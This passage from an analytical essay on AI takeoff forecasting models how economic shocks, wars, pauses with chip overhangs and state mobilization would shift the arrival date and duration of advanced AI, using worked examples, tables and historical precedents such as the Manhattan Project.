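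More runs reduce sampling error but not the uncertainty about the shock rate, which is usually much larger. The historical record of financial crises is consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.8% to 14% a year. If the shocks in the five-run example came at those rates, the chance of arrival after year 24 would be 3.5% at the low end and 20% at the high end.

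## How delays change takeoff duration and the odds of a fast takeoff

A shock before takeoff starts delays the whole takeoff without lengthening it. A shock during takeoff delays only its end, so takeoff lasts longer. The simulation loop can distinguish these cases if it records when each run reaches the start of takeoff as well as the end.

In every run of the worked example, the period before takeoff is twice as long as takeoff itself. Two thirds of the average 1.4-year delay therefore comes before takeoff starts. The remaining third, a little under six months, lengthens takeoff.

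| Run | Chance of a shock before takeoff | Chance of a shock during takeoff | Duration without shocks | Average duration with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.5 years | 0.6 years |
| B | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1 year | 1.15 years |
| C | 18% | 9.5% | 2 years | 2.3 years |
| D | 33% | 18% | 4 years | 4.6 years |
| E | 55% | 33% | 8 years | 9.2 years |

Takeoffs become 15% longer on average, and the mean across the five runs rises from 3.1 years to 3.6. Most takeoffs keep their old length, while the others last three years longer, or occasionally six. Most readers will care more about how often a takeoff is fast or slow than about the average length.

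### The odds of fast against slow

A fast takeoff lasts at most one year, so a run with even one three-year stop during its takeoff can't be fast. Only runs A and B can be fast, and they have a 97.5% and a 95.1% chance, respectively, of completing takeoff without a stop. Adding these chances and dividing by the five runs gives a 38.5% probability of a fast takeoff, down from 40% without stops.

A slow takeoff lasts more than five years. Run E always does. Run D normally takes four years, but one stop makes it seven, and the chance of at least one stop is 18%. Runs A, B and C would each need two stops to become slow; one stop brings Run C to exactly five years. Together, these three runs add only about 0.1 percentage points to the probability of a slow takeoff. Overall, stops raise that probability from 20% to 23.7% and lower the odds of fast against slow from 2.0 to 1.6.

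Most of that fall comes from run D becoming slow. If each stop lasted one year instead of three, run D would need two stops to pass the five-year threshold for a slow takeoff. The slow share would then be 20.4% and the odds 1.9, while the fast share would still be 38.5%. A modeler who reports these odds should check whether many runs lie just below that threshold.

The fast share can't fall much further, however long the stops last. With shocks at 5% a year, a takeoff of at most one year has at least an e^(−0.05), or 95%, chance of avoiding them all, so shocks can remove at most a twentieth of the probability of a fast takeoff. The same bound applies to early arrival dates, with the time to arrival in place of the length of takeoff.

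Takeoff duration and the odds of a fast takeoff depend on the shock rate during takeoff, which could be much higher than the rate before it if governments respond to visible progress with deliberate pauses. If the rate during takeoff is 15% a year, the share of fast takeoffs falls to 36%, the share of slow ones rises to 30%, and the odds of a fast rather than a slow takeoff drop to 1.2 to 1.

The choice of milestones can have an even larger effect. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy to 100% in under a year, but only a 10% chance that it would do so for AI research tasks. Davidson expected AI to automate its own research earlier than the rest of the economy, so research would already be moving quickly by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive work.

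### Why the share of fast takeoffs can also rise

Without shocks, only the takeoffs in runs A to D end by year 12, and two of those four (50%) are fast. With shocks, 54% of the takeoffs that end by year 12 are fast.

No takeoff has become faster. Slower takeoffs are more likely to miss the deadline, so fewer of them remain in the comparison:

| Outcome | Without shocks | With shocks |
|---|---|---|
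| Fast takeoff that ends by year 12 | 40% | 38.5% |
| Longer takeoff that ends by year 12 | 40% | 32.4% |
| Takeoff not over by year 12 | 20% | 29.1% |

Shocks lower the first row by 1.5 percentage points and the second by 7.6. Almost all the loss in the second row comes from run D, which would end at exactly year 12 without a shock, so any shock pushes it past the deadline. Fast takeoffs therefore make up a smaller share of all futures but a larger share of the takeoffs that end in time.

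The later the deadline, the more of the delayed takeoffs it lets back in:

| Takeoffs counted | Fast share without shocks | Fast share with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| End by year 6 | 67% | 70% |
| End by year 12 | 50% | 54% |
| End by year 24 | 40% | 45% |
| End at any time | 40% | 38.5% |

The share drops below 40% only once the deadline is year 30 or later.

A report that gave only the 54% would suggest that wars and crashes speed takeoff up. If it gave only the 38.5%, an official planning for the next twelve years would not learn that a takeoff that ends in that period is more likely to have been fast than the shock-free model implied. The three-way breakdown avoids both problems because its rows cover every future.

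The deadline is often easy to overlook. Davidson's cutoff at 2100 is one example, and a simulation that stops in 2060 and drops its unfinished runs has a deadline too. If adding shocks to such a model raises the share of fast takeoffs, the first thing to check is how many runs the model dropped.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

The stops in the worked example halt every input, so a stop before takeoff can't change the takeoff that follows, although a shock that halts only some inputs can change it.

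Suppose takeoff requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or three orders of magnitude. If better software adds one order of magnitude a year and more chips add half of one (about 3.2-fold), effective compute grows by one and a half orders of magnitude a year, and takeoff lasts two years.

Now suppose software stops improving for two years just before takeoff would have started, while chips keep accumulating. Nobody trains a larger model on the new chips until the stop ends, so the start of takeoff also slips by two years. By then there are ten times as many chips. They supply one of the three factors of ten at once, and the other two take 1.3 years. Takeoff lasts 1.3 years instead of two and ends 1.3 years later than planned. (The two figures match only because the stop is as long as the planned takeoff.)

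| Shock | Takeoff starts | Takeoff lasts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | on time | 2 years | on time |
| Software stops for two years before takeoff, chips grow as usual | 2 years late | 1.3 years | 1.3 years late |
| Software stops for two years before takeoff, chip growth halves | 2 years late | 1.7 years | 1.7 years late |
| Software and chips both stop for two years before takeoff | 2 years late | 2 years | 2 years late |
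| Chip growth stops when takeoff starts and doesn't resume | on time | 3 years | 1 year late |

The two-year stop in software shortens takeoff only if the new chips stay out of use while it lasts. If companies used them to train ever larger models with the old algorithms, takeoff would start on time, run at a third of its normal speed until the stop ended, and last 3.3 years, longer than it would without the stop. The end date would be the same.

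An overhang of this kind can't make takeoff end earlier, because at any date a world without the stop has just as many chips and software at least as good. Takeoff could end earlier only if the stop somehow led people to build more chips than they otherwise would have.

The last row of the table optimistically assumes that software keeps improving tenfold a year with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues model software progress as dependent on computing power for experiments. Their parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed stock of chips adds the same absolute amount to software quality each year, and the thousandfold gain would take more than 400 years. If β is 0.5, it would take about 27 years. Both numbers leave out AI researchers, so they aren't forecasts, but in this model takeoff practically has to wait for more chips.

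The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model allows for both possibilities. In 38% of its runs, once AI had taken over all the research, better research taste alone was enough to make each doubling of AI's research speedup quicker than the last. Stopping the supply of new chips would affect those takeoffs relatively little. In the median run, with better taste alone, each doubling would have taken 20% longer than the one before, so takeoff also relied on new chips and better coding.

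### The dispute over overhangs

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to halt most software progress from about 2030 while they keep building chips. The extra chips would allow larger models whose reasoning people can still read, which should make them easier to oversee. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that these chips would make takeoff much faster if the deal broke down. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, names Davidson as a source of this worry.

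Under the plan, the number of chips in the world would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year would therefore take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it failed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

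This effect is far stronger than in the two-year example, where ten times the chips made takeoff only one and a half times as fast. In the example, extra chips only add to effective compute, whereas in the project's estimate they also speed up research by letting companies run more experiments and more AI researchers at once.

The stronger rule could reverse the earlier result for fast takeoffs. If the number of chips grew 3.2-fold a year during a three-year software stop, there would be 32 times as many at the end, and takeoff would be about 11 times as fast. Even run E's eight-year takeoff would then take about nine months. If one in twenty of the futures in runs C, D and E had such a stop just before takeoff, the share of fast takeoffs would rise by about three percentage points, more than the 1.5 points that shocks during takeoff removed.

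Forethought also points out that the harm depends on what would have happened without the pause. If a chip shortage would have prevented a software-driven explosion, building up chips during the pause creates a fast takeoff that would not otherwise have happened. Unused software advances can accumulate too. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms and requires them to publish the results, but bans the use of the most dangerous ones. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once.

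One of the two main replies is that some steps take time however many chips a company has. In the LessWrong discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader gives the example of a trial whose results take a week to come in. To fit a year of progress into a day, researchers would have to get around practically every such wait on the first attempt. If takeoff needed 26 rounds of week-long trials, each building on the last, it would take at least six months. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of less than a day, but a much weaker objection to takeoff shrinking from four years to one.

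The other reply is that a pause may slow chip purchases. Another reader in the same discussion notes that today's language models fund the build-up. Investors who expect a long ban on better models have less reason to fund new data centers. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argues that uncertainty about returns already keeps investors from putting everything into computing power, and a pause would add to that uncertainty. If chip growth halved during the two-year pause, takeoff would last 1.7 years instead of 1.3, and if chip growth stopped, there would be no overhang.

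This second reply seems strong for a sudden pause that companies and investors expect to last. It is weaker for Plan A, which deliberately keeps chip production going and pays for it with revenue from existing AI. Most other shocks are unlikely to create an overhang. A war over Taiwan, a collapse in investment or a severe energy shortage would affect chips first and leave programmers at work. Those shocks should lengthen takeoff or leave its length unchanged. A modeler should add an overhang only to pauses that exempt chips.

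As a safeguard, Plan A would let each country destroy the other's data centers if it caught the other cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would do this quickly enough, or at all, since it would lose its own data centers in return. Forethought leans toward pausing chip production first and letting software advance slowly, partly because a country can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy them. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects and that systems improved this way may be harder to oversee.

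### The limits forecasters put on duration

The AI Futures forecasters adjust takeoff lengths by hand, and their adjustments can have a larger effect than shocks. Brendan Halstead's method, described in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, is the easiest to reproduce. It covers the time from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Halstead first gives each run a maximum takeoff length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and cuts any longer takeoff to that maximum. Halstead does this because the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip design and production, which would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Halstead also sets a minimum of six months in a randomly chosen quarter of the runs, to allow for unknown steps that can't happen in parallel.

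In the five example runs, the maximum shortens run D in a quarter of cases and run E in half. Run E is then slow only half the time, so the share of slow takeoffs falls from 20% to 10%. The six-month minimum changes nothing because run A already lasts that long. A two-month takeoff stretched to six months would still count as fast, so the minimum matters only to readers who care about the difference between weeks and months.

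| | Fast | Slow | Odds of fast against slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original runs | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Shocks only | 38.5% | 23.7% | 1.6 |
| Halstead's maximum only | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Halstead's maximum, then shocks | 38.5% | 14% | 2.8 |

The modeler should apply a maximum based on faster chip production before adding shocks, because it describes how quickly takeoff could go if nothing interrupted it. In the opposite order, a two-year maximum would shorten a takeoff to two years even if a three-year war had interrupted it. The slow share would then be 12% instead of 14%, and about half the effect of the shocks would disappear.

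Eli Lifland made a similar correction without a formula. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under one year and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because AI might also automate chip production and the wider economy. Like Halstead's maximum, this correction affects long takeoffs much more than short ones. Kokotajlo also moved some probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones.

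By contrast, the August 2026 update to the model makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs rarer. Before the update, a better algorithm improved the simulated AI without any delay for retraining. The model now simulates the leading company's training run, and an improvement takes effect only once an AI has been trained with it. For example, if retraining took two months and takeoff needed four successive generations of AI, takeoff would last at least eight months.

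The new part of the model, which the project built while working on Plan A, also lets forecasters simulate policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. The older version left out the time a company needs to turn a stockpile of chips and algorithms into a better model once a pause ends.

### Does early arrival go with fast takeoff?

In the worked example, the earliest run has the shortest takeoff and the latest has the longest. Current models show the same tendency, but it is weaker and exists partly because their builders assumed it.

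Davidson's reason for expecting the link is that if AI able to do every cognitive task is not very hard to build, it can't be much harder than AI able to do a fifth of them. The distance between the two milestones is then short. Davidson's central estimate was that training the more capable system would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with the algorithms of 2020. Lowering that estimate to 10³¹, which brings the arrival date forward, changed the odds considerably:

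| Takeoff lasts less than | If training takes 10³⁶ operations | If training takes 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The link reverses if the difficulty of the final system stays the same. A longer takeoff then means that AI reaches the 20% mark and starts helping with research sooner. In Davidson's model, shortening takeoff by two years in this way delays its end by three years. This trade-off holds only if nothing else changes. Obstacles to automation that lengthen takeoff could also make early AI less useful in research, in which case a slow takeoff would end late.

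Whether early takeoffs are fast therefore depends on what forecasters are most unsure about. If they are most unsure how hard the final system is to build, early takeoffs tend to be fast. If they mostly agree on that but disagree about how soon AI becomes useful along the way, early takeoffs may not be fast.

In the AI Futures model, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster for two reasons. Some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after AI can do all the coding. The modelers also assumed that runs in which coding ability improves quickly tend to be runs in which research taste does too, so finding this correlation in the output is not evidence for it. Even with both, the tendency is weak. Among runs that reached superhuman coding in 2027, only about a third had doublings that shortened as steeply as in the older model behind *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo suspects that an overhang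 of chips would make late takeoffs extremely fast, and if he is right, later takeoffs could even tend to be faster than earlier ones.

Halstead's August forecast preserves any link in the model between the automated coder's arrival date and takeoff length. Halstead moved the date later by giving more weight to existing runs in which the coder arrives late, rather than by drawing new takeoff lengths. If those runs have longer takeoffs, the reweighting also lengthens the expected takeoff.

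In the worked example, the link between start date and duration doesn't affect the overall odds of a fast takeoff. At a constant shock rate, the chance of a stop during takeoff depends only on how long takeoff lasts, so the fast share falls from 40% to 38.5% however the start dates and durations are paired. The pairing does change the selection effect, as the table below shows. It keeps the same five start dates and five durations but pairs them differently, and counts only takeoffs that end by year 12.

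| How start dates and durations are paired | Fast share without shocks | Fast share with shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Early starts with short takeoffs, as in the example | 50% | 54% |
| Every combination equally likely | 42% | 45% |
| Early starts with long takeoffs | 25% | 23% |

If start date and duration are unrelated, the share of fast takeoffs among those completed by the deadline still rises, because a long takeoff ends later than a short one with the same start. In the reversed pairing the share falls, because the fast takeoffs come late and delays push them past the deadline. So someone who shares Kokotajlo's suspicion should not assume that a takeoff completed within the next twelve years is especially likely to have been fast.

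If the shock rate varies over time, the link also affects the overall odds. Under the earlier guess for the loss of Taiwan's chips, a one-year takeoff during 2027 has about a 2% chance of being interrupted, compared with 5% for one in 2030. If fast takeoffs come early, most end before the risk rises.

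## When a war or a state-backed race speeds AI up

The shocks described so far either delay AI or don't change its date. But a government that is at war or afraid of losing a race may mobilize for AI, using public money, legal powers and scarce supplies to develop it. If mobilization speeds AI up by more than the war delays it, the war is an accelerating shock. The same war can speed AI up in one run and delay it in another, depending on how much time each run has left.

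### What a government could do

The quickest step would be to pool the laboratories, which now split the country's chips among rival projects and repeat many of each other's experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. The total is 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI used.

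Pooling compute has the opposite effect of losing it, so multiplying effective compute by k moves a run forward by ln(k)/g years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, multiplying it by 3.5 moves the run forward by about six and a half months. The formula for self-accelerating growth gives a similar answer, 5.6 months, for a run with one year left and φ at 0.5. Both figures are on the high side because they depend on one project using all the chips at once, which would be hard because Google's chips need different software from Nvidia's and the data centers are far apart.

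A government could also redirect computing power from other uses. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. Much of the rest ran systems such as social media recommendations or belonged to smaller AI companies. Some of this computing power is outside the United States, and if the government cut off paying customers, it would have to replace the lost revenue.

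Pooling and requisitioning move a run forward once, whereas more money, electricity and construction would raise its speed for as long as the effort lasts. Power plants of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, argue that a government could avoid that wait by taking over gas plants that are already on the way. The Defense Production Act lets the US government move its own orders to the front of the queue, and officials invoked it more than a hundred times during the pandemic. Waiving permits would help too, though some companies already build very fast. xAI built its Colossus data center in just over four months, and even sixteen months would have been fast.

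Governments at war also tolerate waste. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, needed a rare form of uranium, and nobody knew the best way to separate it. Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025) quotes the project's head, General Leslie Groves, on how the planners narrowed the options to two, both of which they then built. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, one plant cost $512 million and the other $478 million. A third method, added later, cost $16 million, and a site that made plutonium, a different bomb material, cost $390 million. These four routes to a bomb took about three quarters of the project's $1.9 billion.

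An AI project could similarly pay for several huge training runs with different designs, though that would use up some of the advantage of pooling. Five rival laboratories duplicate work, but they also try five different approaches. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) lists the choice between concentrated and distributed funding among the main trade-offs in a crisis.

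### What holds mobilization back

Until new chip factories open, extra public money mostly changes who gets the existing supply and how much they pay. Even with generous public support, TSMC took about three and a half years to go from breaking ground in Arizona to making chips there. The market is already tight, and Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year.

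A war creates other uses for the supplies that AI development needs. Defense projects in the 1940s needed far more copper than the United States had, so the Manhattan Project borrowed more than 13,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets. In a future war, AI companies would compete with makers of drones, missiles and radar for electronics and engineers. An army might also want data centers for planning and intelligence rather than for AI research.

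Leaders may not mobilize for AI if they expect the war to end before AI could help. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but Germany gave the bomb little priority while it seemed to be winning, and in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Mobilization could bring dates forward most in the runs with the most time left, but those are also the runs in which AI looks least useful for the current war.

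Secrecy slows research by people outside the project. During the Second World War, the US patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. It did so for more than half of applications in fields such as radar and atomic energy, and for 90% in some cases, according to Gross and Sampat (2022) in *Crisis Innovation*. Companies that were not government suppliers moved to other subjects, and fewer inventors built on the secret work. AI companies already keep their best methods secret, so further secrecy might slow outside research less today. Strict security rules could still exclude many of the companies' foreign researchers.

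In a war, an enemy could also slow AI development by attacking the facilities it depends on, whereas nobody bombed the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expects attacks on chip factories and data centers if the United States and China come to see AI as a matter of national security during a war, and suggests that mutual sabotage could significantly delay advanced AI. In the discussion of *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a reader adds attacks on power grids and the collapse of trade between the two countries.

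### How big a national project would be now

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large an American AI project could be. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. The Apollo program reached 0.8%, or $244 billion. They estimated that with three years of funding at the Apollo level, a project could buy the equivalent of 27 million H100s. The project could then train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took and about two years ahead of the trend.

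Very little of that gain came from extra money, because Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, nearly as much as the Apollo-sized budget. They thought pooling the chips would gain about a year by itself, and most of the second year seems to come from putting nearly all of them into a single hundred-day training run. They also warned that such a large jump would need a series of time-consuming test runs, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

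Private spending has since far exceeded both budgets. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) finds that six American technology companies were investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. That is four times Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget, though some of the money goes abroad or to things other than AI. By another measure, American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings rose from an average of 1.3% of GDP between 2009 and 2024 to 2.5%, an increase larger than Apollo's share of GDP at its peak.

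The boom may also continue. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that capital spending by nine large cloud companies, including four Chinese ones, will grow 60% next year. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that American AI construction will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make it a bigger investment boom than the railroads, relative to the economy.

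If the US government now added $244 billion a year, spending would rise by about a quarter. If that bought a quarter more chips every year, with no rise in prices, the stock of chips would end up a quarter larger. At 2.6-fold annual growth, that is a lead of less than three months. Effective compute grows faster, so its lead would be only about five weeks.

One company might match the national project on its own. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If it did so twice more, it would have the equivalent of 28 million H100s at the end of 2027, slightly more than Berg and Ho estimated for the national project. OpenAI's internal forecast of its electricity use implies perhaps 20 million. A state project could still have more computing power than any one company by merging several of that size, so Berg and Ho's estimate for pooling has held up much better than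 their estimate for the budget.

Public money would matter more if private money ran out. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined capital spending of five of these companies to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, so they increasingly depend on lenders and outside investors. If AI investment collapsed, a government that stepped in could prevent much of the delay, but the arrival date would be no earlier than in the baseline.

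### What wartime programs achieved

The atomic bomb is the usual precedent, and it was developed quickly. In late 1942 the Manhattan Project was mostly plans. Twenty-two months later it had 125,000 workers, and it tested the first bomb in July 1945. Brookings puts the cost of the first four devices at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, an average of $5 billion each, compared with $64 billion for the tanks the United States built in the war.

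Peacetime work would almost certainly have taken longer. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that even in wartime, Washington would have rejected such an expensive project if it had not seemed useful against Germany. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, but both already knew that a bomb was possible, and Soviet spies had obtained the American design. The war probably brought the bomb forward by at least several years, though there is no clean historical comparison.

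The atomic bomb is a poor guide to AI in one important way, because no company was going to build it. The war raised spending on the bomb from almost nothing to 0.4% of GDP, whereas AI companies already spend several times that share. Ord (2022), writing about the bomb's lessons for new technologies, adds that the world is not now on the brink of total war and that companies may do the work that competing governments did then.

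Most wartime research was less dramatic. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran it in the United States, grew from eight people in 1940 to 1,500. It paid universities and companies to work on dozens of problems at once, and Gross and Sampat credit this effort with advances in radar, mass-produced penicillin, malaria drugs and other areas. They stress that research in a crisis has to use what one of the agency's leaders called "the basic knowledge at hand". Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, and several countries had radar before the war. The agency sped up the move from the laboratory to the factory.

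Wartime projects displaced other research. *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2022) concludes that the war temporarily shut down basic science and the development of civilian products. This suggests that mobilization would speed AI up most if only engineering and larger training runs remain. If a simulated takeoff is late because nobody has yet had some necessary idea, a crash program could make it even later.

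Some benefits took decades to appear. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, find that the research contracts led to clusters of technology companies whose effects lasted until at least the 1970s. A simulated run could gain from benefits this slow only if it had many years left.

American aircraft factories provide the best data on whether pressure makes producers more efficient. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, which some economists considered impossible. The industry built about twice that many in 1944 alone. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) used monthly records from 61 plants to find out how much of the increase in output came from higher productivity. Ilzetzki looked at changes in demand for a whole type of aircraft, such as bombers, because these depended on the course of the war and not on any one plant. Comparing plants by the size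 of their orders would have been misleading, since the military gave its orders to plants that it expected to perform well.

For every extra 1% of demand, productivity on the average production line rose by about a third of a percent. In plants running near capacity, the gains over the following year were 60% to 100% larger. Managers there switched from building planes almost by hand to using assembly lines, bought more parts from outside suppliers and worked harder to retain staff.

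Field reaches the opposite conclusion for American manufacturing as a whole. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) reports that output per unit of labor and capital fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941. By 1948 productivity was about ten years behind its earlier trend. *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) reports an even steeper fall during the war years, of 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. Factories had to switch to goods they had never made, and shortages left them idle or hoarding supplies.

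The two results are compatible. Field gives the example of a factory that gets steadily better at building one bomber and then has to start over with a newer model that costs three times as much. Productivity rises on each production line but may fall over the whole period. Whether it does depends on how many old bombers a new one is worth, and no market ever set their relative price. At least one prominent economist, Robert Gordon, remains unconvinced by Field. The comparison of 1941 with 1948 is the stronger evidence, since both were essentially peacetime years for the economy.

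In a mobilization for AI, chipmakers would probably resemble Ilzetzki's plants at first, because they are already near capacity and the government would want more of what they make now. If the government then tried to convert other factories to make AI chips, Field's account would fit better, and most of the losses would fall on the rest of the economy.

The Covid-19 vaccines are an example of a state-backed speedup in peacetime. American regulators authorized the first vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. The American program, Operation Warp Speed, committed roughly $18 billion in 2020, and its planners modeled it on the Manhattan Project. It paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which risked wasting the doses but saved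 months.

The vaccines clearly came sooner than they would have without the emergency, but the program was only part of the reason. Researchers had worked on the underlying methods for decades, and Pfizer developed its vaccine without the program's research money, although it did have a large advance order. The program also affected other patients. A drug for thyroid eye disease was unavailable for several months because the factory that filled its vials had to fill priority orders for vaccines instead.

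### The break-even point for a war

Suppose a war stops AI progress completely for d years, after which mobilization lets work run at m times its former speed. A run with R years left then takes d + R/m years instead of R. It arrives sooner only if R − R/m is greater than d, which means:

R > d × m / (m − 1)

If a war stops work for two years and work then resumes at 1.5 times its former speed, the break-even point is six years. A run with exactly six years left loses two years to the war, then does six years of work in four, so it finishes on its original date.

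| Length of the stop | Break-even at 1.25 times the speed | At 1.5 times | At 2 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1 year | 9 months |
| 1 year | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 10 years | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3 years | 15 years | 9 years | 6 years | 4.5 years |

The break-even point is always longer than the stop, so a run that would have finished while progress was stopped will finish later no matter how much mobilization follows. If the shock only slows progress, d is the delay it causes, not its full length. In a war over Taiwan, the loss of chips would delay progress by roughly one and a half to three years and would also limit how much faster work could go afterwards. At 1.25 times the former speed, the break-even point would be between 7.5 and 15 years.

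Pooling the laboratories makes the condition slightly easier to meet. If pooling moves the run forward by J years as soon as work resumes, the condition becomes R > (d × m − J)/(m − 1). If J is the six and a half months calculated earlier, the break-even point for the two-year stop falls from six years to 4.9.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that mobilization lasts until AI arrives. If it lasts only b years, it saves at most (m − 1) × b years. At 1.5 times the former speed, mobilization takes four years to make up for a two-year stop. The table shows how much later AI arrives in each run of the worked example if the war begins at year 1. Negative numbers mean AI arrives earlier.

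| Run | Time left at year 1 | Mobilization lasts until arrival | Mobilization lasts 5 years | Mobilization lasts 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 years | +1.8 years | +1.8 years | +1.8 years |
| B | 2 years | +1.3 years | +1.3 years | +1.3 years |
| C | 5 years | +0.3 years | +0.3 years | +1.0 years |
| D | 11 years | −1.7 years | −0.5 years | +1.0 years |
| E | 23 years | −5.7 years | −0.5 years | +1.0 years |

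If mobilization never ends, the war makes the mean arrival date earlier, from year 9.3 to year 8.5, but the median later, from year 6 to year 6.3. AI arrives at year 3.3 in the earliest run and year 18.3 in the latest, so the distribution is narrower. If mobilization lasts two years, AI arrives later in every run than it would have without the war.

Two years may be more realistic for a war in the next few years. If algorithms speed up in step with chips, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the stock of chips must grow 4.2-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold for progress to run 1.5 times as fast. Chips improve by roughly 30% a year for the same price, so in the long run spending would have to rise 3.2-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion, it would reach about $10 trillion after two years, almost a third of US GDP, and the whole of GDP after three. At the height of the Second World War,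 all government purchases came to 44% of GDP. Epoch AI similarly expects that even fourfold annual growth in computing power would soon require companies to more than double their spending every year, which they could do only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

A later mobilization could last longer, because the baseline growth it has to exceed would be slower. By 2058, chips grow only 1.25-fold a year on METR's schedule. A mobilization that ran 1.5 times as fast would need 1.4-fold growth, which would require spending to rise by only about 8% a year. A war in the 2040s is therefore more plausible as an accelerating shock than a war in 2028, provided that AI progress is limited by chips rather than by a missing idea.

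### A race without fighting

If two governments race without going to war, d is close to zero, so any speedup brings the date forward and there is no break-even point. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needed a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. A race might also make governments less willing to agree on a pause, which would remove a possible delay from some runs.

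Mobilization takes time even when a country isn't at war. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States had been rearming for a year and a half, but Field calculates that it had done barely 5% of its defense spending for 1940 to 1945. Only one in twelve of the planes for that period was finished. Mobilization peaked in November 1943, almost two years after the attack. The Manhattan Project took about as long to reach its largest workforce. An AI mobilization might take less time because the companies and factories already exist, but new chip factories and power plants would take longer.

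If work continues at its old speed during a build-up of b years and then runs at m times that speed, a run with more than b years left arrives earlier by

(R − b) × (1 − 1/m)

and a run with less than b years left doesn't change. For a race that begins at year 1 and eventually raises the speed to 1.5 times, the five runs arrive earlier by these amounts:

| Run | Time left at year 1 | One-year build-up | Two-year build-up |
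|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 years | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 years | 4 months | 0 |
| C | 5 years | 1.3 years | 1 year |
| D | 11 years | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| E | 23 years | 7.3 years | 7 years |

The large gains for runs D and E again depend on a mobilization that never weakens. If it lasted only five years at full strength, no run could gain more than two and a half years.

A real build-up would be gradual and would barely shorten the early runs. If the speed rises evenly from normal to 1.5 times normal over two years, a run with six months left finishes ten days sooner, and a run with a year left finishes five weeks sooner.

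Pooling is the one measure that might work quickly enough to move the earliest dates. It needs no new factories, but five rival companies would have to combine their staff, code and security rules. Suppose the merger stops research for three months and then multiplies effective compute by 3.5. With self-accelerating growth and φ at 0.5, a run with one year left finishes two and a half months early. A run with six months left gains nothing, because the pause cancels out the later speedup. Pooling could therefore bring forward a superhuman AI researcher expected in 2027 by a few months at most, and only if the government acts soon.

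### What mobilization does to takeoff duration

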